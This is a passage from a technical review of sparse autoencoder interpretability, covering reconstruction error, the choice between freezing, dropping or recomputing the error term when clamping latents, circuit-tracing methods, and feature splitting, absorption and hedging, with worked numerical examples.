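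The sum over $j \notin S$ contains the directions that the dictionary lacks. The sum over $j \in S$ is error that the SAE introduces by misestimating a latent's activation or learning its direction imprecisely. Engels and colleagues suggest that missing directions and the dense component make up most of the linear error, and that introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error. If so, widening the dictionary reduces the linear error by adding missing directions.

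They tested this interpretation on artificial data for which they knew the answer. They treated reconstructions as real activations, passed them through the SAE again with some latents removed, and added noise either to the input, to imitate the dense component, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts of the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise, so its success depends on the artificial data resembling real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that this resemblance is incomplete, because a real activation is surrounded by a region where small changes barely affect the output, and the activations they assembled from SAE latents lacked this region.

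The interpretation also assumes that introduced error is not a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they would underestimate introduced error if this were false, and it is false in the worked example. If the activation contains non-negative amounts $g_1$ and $g_2$ of the two decoder directions, the encoder computes the correct value for latent 1 but computes $0.2\, g_1 + 0.92\, g_2$ for latent 2. Both values are non-negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the error in latent 2 is linear in $x$. The regression would count all of it as linear error, although the dictionary already has the direction.

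An experiment by Engels and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They kept the decoder directions of several SAEs fixed but replaced the encoder with a slower search for better activations, using the same number of active latents. The total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear error barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from the linear part, even though the dictionary had gained no new directions. They suggest that the search corrected easy errors, such as activations that were too low.

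The two parts also differ modestly in other ways. Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose error divided about equally and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE for the linear error left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, against 59 per cent for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. They also added each part back to the reconstruction while the model ran. Each part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more than its size would predict. The nonlinear error therefore matters for the output even if it contains no concept that a larger dictionary could learn. If it consists of the SAE's own mistakes, adding it back helps by cancelling them.

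### How strongly the latents affect the output

The effect of the error term doesn't show how much the latents themselves matter, which Jack Lindsey examined in the same issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He used an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. For each latent, he sampled tokens on which it was active, set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. He compared this with the effect of other changes of the same length to the activation vector. Some were in random directions, which he considered a weak baseline for the reason Gurnee gives, and others were more structured. Lindsey concluded that the latents affect the output considerably more than chance would predict, but called the results preliminary.

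Ablating a latent and doubling it shift the activation equally far, but Lee and Heimersheim point out that ablation had a much larger effect in Lindsey's experiment. They relate this to their own finding that subtracting part of the original activation affected the output more than other changes of equal length. Some of an ablation's effect may therefore come from removing something that was present, regardless of which concept it represented.

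Lee and Heimersheim also tested latents that were inactive in the text by adding their decoder directions to the activation. Directions from all the SAEs they tried affected the output more than uniformly random ones did. They also compared the directions with artificial activation differences that had realistic covariance. Directions from sparser SAEs had larger effects than this second baseline, while those from some other SAEs had smaller effects. These results support Lindsey's conclusion that the latents matter to the model, but not a general claim that they matter more than other directions in which activations vary.

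### What an ablation leaves behind

The latents and the error term can both affect the output, so a concept can reach the later layers through either. In the worked example, ablating latent 1 still left a later layer with 0.5 of its original reading of 1.75. If that layer responds in the same way to any value above 0.4, the output does not change at all. (Absorption can have the same result, but there the rest of the concept is in another latent.)

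An incomplete ablation is therefore a bigger problem for a negative result than for a positive one. If the output changes, the part of the activation that the researcher removed must have affected it, whatever remains in the error term. The size of the change is less informative, because it understates the concept's influence if the error term holds more of the concept, and overstates it if the latent's activation was too high and the error term was compensating.

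Engels and colleagues describe three sources of error, which would affect an ablation differently. If the SAE lacks one of several directions that make up a concept, the ablation leaves all of that direction in place. If the SAE misestimates the activation of the ablated latent, the ablation leaves only the misestimated amount. Dense noise and errors in other latents may be unrelated to the concept, in which case the ablation could be complete even if the error term is large.

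None of these studies identifies a named concept in the error term and shows that it survives an ablation. The algebra shows that a concept can survive this way, and the measurements show that the error term is large enough, and affects the output enough, for this to matter. The regression can't show whether it happens for a particular concept, because a direction for token position would count as linear error just as a missing part of the Golden Gate Bridge concept would. The average unexplained variance can't show this either, because an SAE that misses 20 per cent of the variance could capture one concept completely and another not at all. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, since Templeton and colleagues found that how often a particular chemical element, city, animal or food occurred in the data predicted whether a dictionary had a latent for it. Ablating a latent for cities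 in general might therefore remove the concept of London but leave much of the concept of a particular small town intact.

A researcher could test whether the error term contains part of a concept by finding the direction in it that best predicts the concept and removing that direction along with the latent. If the output changes only when both are removed, a researcher who ablated the latent alone would have wrongly concluded that the concept didn't affect the output. As a control, the researcher could remove a direction of similar size that doesn't predict the concept. Removing the whole error term would also remove the rest of the concept, but it would remove everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct as well.

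## Whether to freeze, drop or recompute the error

Researchers who clamp a latent treat the error term in one of three ways. Freezing adds back the error term from before the edit. Dropping passes only the edited reconstruction to the next layer. Recomputing takes a new error term from the activation that arrives after an edit. With a clamp at one site, freezing and recomputing give the same activation, because an activation is always the sum of its reconstruction and its error. Dropping changes the activation even in this case. When a study has SAEs at several sites, freezing and recomputing also give different results.

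### Freezing

Steering studies usually freeze the error term. Templeton and colleagues left it unchanged when they clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Wu and colleagues did the same in their clamping runs, adding back the error of the unclamped reconstruction. Their main results use additive steering, which also preserves the error because it never splits the activation into a reconstruction and an error. The treatment of the error therefore cannot explain any difference they found between clamping and adding. Ferrao and colleagues describe freezing as the convention in SAE software libraries such as SAE-Lens, and they follow it because it preserves information that the SAE failed to capture.

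The best argument for freezing is that it isolates the edit, so researchers can compare the clamped model directly with the unmodified one.

It isn't always obvious from a paper which convention a study used. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse harmful requests more often. According to the description of their main experiments, they combined the steered reconstruction with the error term before passing it on, so they froze the error. But their appendix, read alone, suggests that they dropped it, because it describes passing the edited reconstruction to the next component and treats adding the error term as an optional way to counter the reconstruction loss.

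O'Brien and colleagues used the original model without an SAE as their baseline, which is correct if they kept the error. If they dropped it, the comparison would mix the effect of the clamp with the effect of losing the error term. But they report that substituting the unclamped reconstruction left Phi-3 Mini's benchmark scores largely unchanged, so the lower scores after clamping probably come mostly from the clamp, whether or not they kept the error.

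In a single-site steering run, freezing the error term means only that the clamp itself doesn't alter it on the current token. The error term still changes during generation, because each new token has its own activation and its own error. Once a clamp changes one word of the output, the model processes a different text, so an error term saved from an unclamped conversation would belong to other words.

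Freezing the error may preserve the concept the researcher meant to remove. In the worked example, ablating latent 1 left a later layer with 29 per cent of its original reading, all of it from the error term.

### Dropping

Dropping the error prevents this, since only the reconstruction reaches the next layer. It is also the right way to test whether the latents are sufficient by themselves. If a model can still do a task when it receives only the reconstruction, the latents must contain enough information for the task. Gao and colleagues dropped the error for this purpose when they measured how much worse GPT-4 predicts text from a reconstruction.

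As a way to test one latent, however, dropping adds an unrelated edit. It removes everything that the SAE missed, whether or not it has anything to do with the clamped concept. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, provide data on how much this can matter. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, and trained TopK SAEs on the vectors in which it summarizes an image. Their method amplifies all the active latents of an image at once, without using any labels. If $b$ is the decoder's constant vector and $\gamma$ the amplification factor, dropping the error gives

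$$b + \gamma(\hat{x} - b)$$

while keeping it gives

$$x + (\gamma - 1)(\hat{x} - b)$$

The versions with and without the error differ by exactly $e(x)$. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the version without the error as a baseline, with $\gamma = 1.5$. Their own method keeps the error, multiplies the shift by a further factor $\lambda$, and then rescales the result to the length of $x$. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified correctly on three data sets. The first number in each cell is for ViT-B/32 and the second is for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches.

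| Vector passed on | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 / 64.0 | 51.8 / 55.1 | 56.6 / 61.1 |
| Reconstruction | 58.2 / 63.4 | 48.1 / 51.4 | 36.3 / 54.8 |
| Amplified reconstruction | 62.7 / 66.8 | 49.4 / 53.3 | 39.5 / 58.8 |
| Original plus amplified shift | 64.5 / 68.1 | 52.7 / 56.1 | 58.1 / 62.9 |

The proper baseline for an edit without the error term is the unedited reconstruction. Compared with that, amplifying the reconstruction raised accuracy in all six cases, by between 1.3 and 4.5 percentage points. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that amplification is not a reliable intervention because it gave worse results than the original model on two of the three data sets, but those worse results came from dropping the error term.

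Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing dropping the error with keeping it. However, the two versions also differ in the rescaling and the factor $\lambda$, so the gap between the last two rows is not the effect of the error term alone. A clean comparison would apply the same clamp to the same inputs and vary only whether the error is frozen, dropped or recomputed. Neither Chatzoudis and colleagues nor the language-model studies above report one.

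The damage from dropping the error also varies. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet but only 3 on CIFAR-100, and hardly affected Phi-3 Mini's benchmark scores. Reconstructing the vector at every layer, instead of only the last, lowered accuracy in four of the six cases and raised it slightly in the other two. A researcher who drops the error therefore has to measure the damage for each model, task and set of sites.

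### Recomputing at a second site

A clamp at one layer changes the activations at all later layers. If one of those layers has an SAE, the researcher has to decide which error term to use there. Suppose again that the clamped activation from the worked example, $x' = (5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, reaches a second site unchanged and that the SAE there has the same dictionary. The next table shows the activation each convention passes on from the second site and how much of each decoder direction it contains. Before the clamp, the activation contained 1.25 of each.

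| At the second site | Activation passed on | Amount of $d_1$ | Amount of $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | $(5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ | 5 | 1.25 |
| Freeze | $(6.20,\ 1.60,\ 0.5)$ | 5 | 2.00 |
| Drop | $(6.29,\ 1.72,\ 0)$ | 5 | 2.15 |

All three options give the intended amount of $d_1$, but only recomputing leaves the amount of $d_2$ unchanged. Freezing raises it by 0.75, because the encoder's estimate of latent 2 is further off after the clamp and the old error term doesn't fully correct it. If a later layer uses $d_2$ to choose the next word, clamping latent 1 will seem to affect that choice through the second concept, an effect that doesn't exist in the original model.

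Freezing can also remove an effect that the original model has. Suppose the layers between the two sites add 0.4 times the first coordinate to the third. Without the clamp, the second site receives $(2,\ 1,\ 1.3)$. With the clamp, it receives $(5.75,\ 1,\ 2.8)$, so the clamp raises the third coordinate by 1.5. The dictionary has no direction with a nonzero third coordinate, so the whole increase is in the error term. Recomputing passes on 2.8, freezing returns the coordinate to 1.3, and dropping sets it to zero.

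In general, the activation after recomputing differs from the activation after freezing by the change in the error term. Let $z$ be the activation at the second site without the clamp and $z'$ the activation with it. The difference is

$$e(z') - e(z)$$

A researcher can compute this vector from one run with the clamp and one without. If it is small and the later layers aren't unusually sensitive to it, the choice between freezing and recomputing makes little difference. In the first version of the example, its length is 0.75, which is greater than the original error term's length of 0.52.

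### Two causal questions

Recomputing and freezing at later sites answer different questions. Recomputing gives the total effect of the clamp, by whatever route it reaches the output. Freezing gives the effect that travels through the latents at the second site while the error term stays at its old value. If $Y(z)$ is the output that the model produces from activation $z$, and $\hat{z}'$ is the reconstruction of $z'$, then the two effects are

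$$\text{total} = Y(z') - Y(z)$$

$$\text{through latents} = Y(\hat{z}' + e(z)) - Y(z)$$

The effect through latents can be smaller or larger than the total effect. In the version of the example where the third coordinate rises, the total effect on an output that depends only on that coordinate is 1.5, and the effect through latents is zero. If the output depends only on the amount of $d_2$, the total effect is zero and the effect through latents is 0.75. Here, an opposite change in the error term cancels the positive effect through the latents in the original model.

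The researcher can also measure the opposite route, by holding every latent at the second site at its old value and letting only the error term change:

$$\text{through error} = Y(\hat{z} + e(z')) - Y(z)$$

If this is far from zero, the clamp affects the output partly through something the second SAE hasn't modelled. The effects of the two routes add up to the total effect when $Y$ is linear, but otherwise they may not. Suppose a later layer produces a warning only if the first coordinate is above 5 and the third is above 2. In the example with the rising third coordinate, changing only the latents gives $(6.20,\ 1.60,\ 1.3)$ and changing only the error gives $(1.55,\ 0.40,\ 2.8)$, so neither produces the warning. The full clamp gives $(5.75,\ 1,\ 2.8)$, which does. A researcher who measured only the separate routes would conclude that the clamp has no effect.

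When the goal is to control a model, the relevant effect is the total one, because users see the output of the whole model, not just the part that passes through labelled latents. Clamping at one site, with no SAE at later layers, produces the total effect automatically. Templeton and colleagues therefore froze the error only at the layer where they clamped, and all later layers could respond to the change.

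The total effect may be too broad to test an explanation. Suppose a researcher claims that a latent for a city activates a latent for its country at a later layer, which then leads the model to name the country's capital. If clamping the city latent changes the capital the model names, that is consistent with the claim, but the influence might have run entirely through the later layer's error term. Freezing that error term tests whether the route through the latents is enough to change the answer. The result still depends on how accurately the later encoder encodes its input after the clamp, since inaccurate encoding can create an effect, as it did with $d_2$.

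Freezing the error at later sites causes a further problem for ablation. Suppose an ablation at the first site removes a concept completely, including any part of it in the error term there. The error term saved at the second site comes from the run without the ablation, so it may contain part of the concept, and adding it puts that part back. This can happen again at every later site with a saved error. If an ablation has no effect under these conditions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

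### Error terms in circuit studies

Circuit studies have to make this choice at many sites, because they try to trace how latents at successive layers produce an output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, puts SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of each layer's attention and its MLP, which processes each token separately. It represents the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are the latents and the error terms.

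Marks and colleagues estimate how much each node contributes to a behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and keep the nodes that contribute most. They check the resulting circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. Error nodes can respond to changes at earlier nodes, so the method recomputes an error if the circuit includes its node. This lets them measure how much of the behaviour depends on the error terms, but error nodes have no labels, so the explanation of a circuit that needs one is incomplete at that point.

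Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the circuits' performance, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This is probably because all information from earlier layers must pass through the residual stream. A single attention or MLP component only adds its output to that stream, so removing part of that output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

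Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) freezes the errors instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation. For a given prompt, they replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and add the difference between the real and predicted outputs as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run.

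With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt however badly the transcoders predict, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement would respond to an edit in the same way. Holding the attention patterns and the scaling of the activations fixed makes the direct influence of one latent on another linear, and so much easier to calculate. In the resulting graph, an error node can influence later nodes but no earlier node can influence it, so the graph can show that an output depends on something unmodelled, but not what caused the unmodelled part.

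Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing latents in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. In these patching experiments, they hold the outputs within a chosen range of layers fixed, apart from the edit, and let the later layers respond. If inhibiting a group of latents changes later latents and the output as predicted, this provides support for the graph that the exact match on the unedited prompt cannot. The check covers only the latents and prompts the researchers choose to test, and it misses effects that would normally develop within the fixed layers.

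### Declining to steer

A fourth option is to leave the activation alone when the error is large. Chatzoudis and colleagues do this with a threshold on the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained for a single image:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(x) = \frac{\lVert e(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means the reconstruction is further from $x$ than $\mu$ is.

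Their reason for the threshold follows from the way they steer. Because they amplify all active latents together, the shift is a multiple of $\hat{x} - b$, which equals $x - b - e(x)$. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the activation before rescaling is

$$x + \alpha(x - b) - \alpha\, e(x)$$

The middle term moves the image away from the centre of the data and so exaggerates whatever makes it distinctive. The last term is unwanted and grows in proportion to the length of the error.

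To test the threshold, they trained one SAE on images from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together and used it with ViT-B/32 on these and six other data sets. Steering every image helped on CIFAR-100, where the average unexplained share was about 0.21, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was about 0.44. It reduced accuracy by 3 points on CUB-200, where the share was about 1.93. They then set the threshold without labels, at a chosen percentile of the unexplained shares on the training images of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. These are the results for the 99th percentile on the data sets other than those two:

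| Data set | No steering | All images steered | With threshold | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.1% |
| SUN | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 7.0% |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.8% |
| EuroSAT | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.5% |

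The threshold prevented the large losses on Aircraft and SUN, mostly by turning steering off. It also removed most of the gain on Caltech101 and all of it on Food101, where steering helped slightly even though almost every image was above the threshold. Chatzoudis and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such gains. A large error therefore signals a risk that steering will do harm, but does not reliably predict it.

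A small error doesn't guarantee that steering is safe either. On EuroSAT, with a stricter threshold at the 90th percentile, 54 per cent of the images were steered and accuracy was 30.39, lower than when all or none were steered. Steering reduced accuracy overall on the images that passed the threshold, and would have raised it slightly on those excluded.

The Tiny-ImageNet figures warrant some caution. With the loosest threshold, 99.34 per cent of the images were still steered, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than when all were steered. Leaving 0.66 per cent unsteered can change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two runs must have differed in something besides the threshold.

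It is also unclear how well this approach would work for clamping a single latent. Clamping one latent shifts the activation along one decoder direction, whatever the size of the error, so the unwanted term $-\alpha\, e(x)$ doesn't arise. A large error could still indicate that the input is unlike the SAE's training data and that the latent's encoded value is unreliable. That would matter much more for ablation than for additive steering.

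In an experiment on what a model uses, a threshold also restricts the conclusion to inputs that the SAE reconstructs well, which may not be typical. If a dictionary lacks a direction for some rare form of a concept, the threshold will tend to exclude the texts where that form appears, and the ablation will look more complete than it is. Researchers can detect this by running the clamp on the excluded inputs too, even if a deployed system would not, and reporting the effect separately for inputs above and below the threshold.

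## Split and absorbed features, and what clamping them does

Even if an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, it can divide a concept among its latents so that clamping one of them fails to control the concept. The loss rewards accurate reconstructions from few or weak activations, but it doesn't require each concept to have its own latent. As dictionaries grow, narrow latents replace some of the broad ones, and the remaining broad ones fail to activate on some inputs that fit their concept.

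### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting after training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the one of 34 million.

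Splitting does not necessarily make a dictionary harder to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of two latents for words starting with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. Both are easy to find, and the distinction is useful in some contexts.

Splitting and absorption affect what a clamp changes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) considers a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. A comma is also a punctuation mark, so the comma latent's decoder direction has to include the punctuation direction. Ablating the comma latent therefore removes both concepts from a comma, and no single latent can be ablated to remove punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)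 points out that the missing broad category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

### Absorption in a spelling task

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent still exists and its strongest examples fit its label. Chanin and colleagues studied it using a task with an unambiguous answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, several words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to name. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a classifier that takes the inner product of the activation with one learned vector. If the probe for S correctly identifies a word as starting with S, the activation contains that information, and a latent for that concept ought to be active.

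For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. They did this for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the latents classified words worse than the probes did in every dictionary. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In dictionaries with many active latents per token, they missed few of the right words but were often active on the wrong ones.

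One latent at layer 3 classifies words starting with S fairly well (its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1). But it does not activate on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and Gemma can spell; a latent for variants of "short" activates instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

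To find out whether Gemma uses that component, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, keeping the error term. They measured Gemma's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. Something else in the latent's decoder direction could have caused this effect, so they removed the probe's direction from the decoder direction and repeated the ablation. The effect almost disappeared, so Gemma was getting the letter S from the "short" latent.

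Chanin and colleagues then counted a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for its letter are at zero, and one other latent has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. That latent must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. To avoid counting ordinary splitting as absorption, they allow a letter to have more than one main latent. They add another latent if it improves the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, as the second L latent does.

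Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It varied widely between letters but had no obvious pattern across layers. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma, because at about layer 18 attention copies the letter to the position where the model writes its answer, and edits to the word after that layer have little effect.

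On an absorbed word, the main latents are already at zero, so ablating them does not change the activation. The absorption rate is therefore a minimum for how often this ablation has no effect on words whose first letter the probe can detect. Chanin and colleagues think the rate underestimates absorption, because it misses words where the main latents are weakly active and words where several latents share the absorbed concept.

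### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The same pattern appears in artificial data with known concepts. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four perpendicular directions, one for each concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then let the second concept occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the first concept then stayed inactive whenever the second was present, and the decoder direction for the second contained both concepts' directions.

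The arithmetic takes only two directions. Let $s$ stand for "starts with S" and $t$ for the word "short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length one. An ordinary S-word such as "sand" has the activation $s$ (leaving out its own meaning), while "short" has $s + t$. With one latent for each direction, both latents are at 1 on "short", and their summed activation is 2. Suppose instead that the dictionary contains

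$$d_1 = s, \qquad d_2 = \frac{s + t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_1 = s - t, \qquad w_2 = \sqrt{2}\; t$$

On "sand", the general latent's activation is 1 and the merged latent's is 0. On "short", the general latent's activation is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the merged latent's is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which reconstructs $s + t$ exactly. Both dictionaries have zero error on both words and the same sparsity penalty on "sand". On "short", the penalty is 1.41 with the merged latent instead of 2, so it favours the merged latent.

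Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result with a decoder direction of $s + t$, which is longer than one. The merged latent then needs an activation of only 1, and their penalty leaves out the length of the decoder direction, so the saving is larger. They also show that absorption can develop gradually. Give the general latent the encoder vector $s - \delta t$ and the specific latent the decoder direction $t + \delta s$, with $\delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the penalty does include the length of the decoder direction, the cost of "short" is

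$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

Absorption can occur without a penalty on activations. Chanin and colleagues also found it with a TopK variant, which only limits the number of active latents. Using one latent instead of two lets another be active within that limit, which allows a better reconstruction.

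Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept, the general latent stayed weakly active on some inputs as a correction. With both concepts present at strength 1, its activation was 0.22, because the specific latent already supplied about 0.78 of the general direction. With the general concept at strength 0.75, the general latent was inactive. Ablating the general latent would remove 22 per cent of the general concept on the first input and none on the second.

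### What a clamp does to an absorbed concept

The next table shows how much of the letter direction $s$ and the word direction $t$ the activations for "sand" and "short" contain after each of several edits with the merged dictionary.

| Edit | "sand": $s$ | "short": $s$ | "short": $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General latent set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| General latent set to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
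| General latent set to −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged latent set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged latent multiplied by 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $s$ subtracted once | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating the general latent removes the letter on "sand" but leaves it fully in place on "short". Ablating the merged latent removes both the letter and the word, so a change in the output could come from either. Multiplying the merged latent by five raises both the letter and the word to 5.

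In the third row, setting the general latent to 1, its value on every ordinary S-word, adds the letter a second time, because the merged latent has already supplied it. Re-encoding the edited activation, $2s + t$, doesn't reveal the mistake, since the general latent is $2 - 1 = 1$, as intended, and the merged latent is still 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact, so the error term doesn't reveal it either.

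No single clamp value removes the letter from both words. Clamping to 0 works for "sand" and clamping to −1 works for "short", but −1 overshoots on "sand". Subtracting $s$ once works for both, because absorption has damaged the general latent's encoder but left its decoder direction correct. Additive steering is therefore safer than clamping here, but it still needs the right amount for each input, since subtracting $s$ from "dog" would leave a negative amount of the letter. The probe could supply that amount, because $s \cdot x$ is 1 for "sand" and "short" and 0 for "dog". In a real model, though, the directions overlap, so the probe's output would include parts of other concepts.

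In the table, the merged latent is assumed to contain the letter and the word in equal parts. In the Gemma example, the cosine similarity of 0.12 means only a small part of the "short" latent's direction is about the letter. On the word "short", the latent's high activation makes up for this. Multiplying that activation by five would add four times the latent's normal contribution to the letter, along with a much larger amount of everything else in its direction.

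Chanin and colleagues also tested clamping by trying to make Gemma name a different first letter for a word. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero, and the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. With the best dictionaries at layers 7 to 9, the edit replaced the letter to a substantial degree. Narrower dictionaries worked better than wider ones, and those with about 75 to 150 active latents per token worked best. These results are averages, and the edit succeeded completely on some words but had no effect on others.

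This fits absorption, because on an absorbed word the first clamp changes nothing and the old letter remains. But the second clamp still adds the new letter, so absorption explains an unchanged answer only if the old letter outweighs the new one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chanin and colleagues don't report whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones, and a weak latent for the new letter could cause the same failures.

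### Absorption scores and intervention tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, extend the absorption measure to every layer and to partial or shared absorption. Chanin and colleagues had outlined a way to do this without ablations. If $p$ is the probe's direction, the share of the letter that latent $j$ supplies is

$$\frac{f_j(x)\; d_j \cdot p}{x \cdot p}$$

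For "short" in the worked example, this share is 0 for the general latent and 1 for the merged latent. In the partial absorption example, the shares are about 0.22 and 0.78. The original count would not have included this case because the general latent is not at zero.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses two versions of the absorption score to compare its SAE design with ordinary ones, on first letters and families of related concepts. Mean absorption measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents fall short of the probe's reading. Full absorption requires the main latents to be nearly inactive and another latent to contribute at least 40 per cent of the reading.

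These scores are quicker to compute than ablations but provide weaker evidence about clamping. They show that the concept would remain in the activation after ablating the main latents, but not whether the model uses what remains. They also don't measure what else clamping the absorbing latent would change.

Other tests in *SAEBench* do change latents. Two of them set groups of 5 to 500 latents to zero and measure the result with probes. Spurious Correlation Removal takes a classifier that has learned to use both gender and profession, and tests whether ablating the gender latents helps it recognize profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one class damages only that class's probe. Neither test runs the rest of the language model, so they measure what the ablation removes from the activation, not how it changes the model's behaviour.

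Two further tests measure behaviour. In RAVEL, researchers copy selected latent values from one word to another, for instance from Tokyo to Paris, to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The unlearning test clamps latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they are active, then checks whether the model does worse on hazardous biology questions and as well as before on other subjects. This clamp could miss an absorbed concept, because it changes a latent only when that latent is active.

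### Changing the dictionary

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that using a narrower one creates a different problem, which they call hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated concepts, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second concept into the latent for the first.

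One of their examples has a single latent and two perpendicular concepts. The general concept $s$ occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with the specific concept $t$ on 10 per cent. Suppose the latent has the same unit vector $v$ for its encoder and decoder. Its squared error on an input is then $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (v \cdot x)^2$. With $v = s$, the average error is 0.10, all of it from the missing $t$. The minimum is at about

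$$v = 0.96\, s + 0.29\, t$$

where the average error is 0.07. The latent now reconstructs "sand" slightly wrongly in exchange for a better reconstruction of "short".

Clamping this latent has a different side effect from clamping an absorbed one. Raising it by 5 adds 4.8 of $s$ and 1.4 of $t$ on any input, because hedging mixes $t$ into the decoder direction itself. Additive steering with this latent therefore has the same side effect as clamping it. In absorption, the general latent keeps a clean decoder direction, so additive steering can still use it.

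To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents cover. The researchers compared the change with that in an SAE trained for just as long without new latents, and subtracted the change expected along random directions. Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets took over part of an existing latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

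There may be no correct SAE width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE could provide a complete list of concepts that don't break down further. They moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes and found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Bussmann and colleagues cite that paper's result that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

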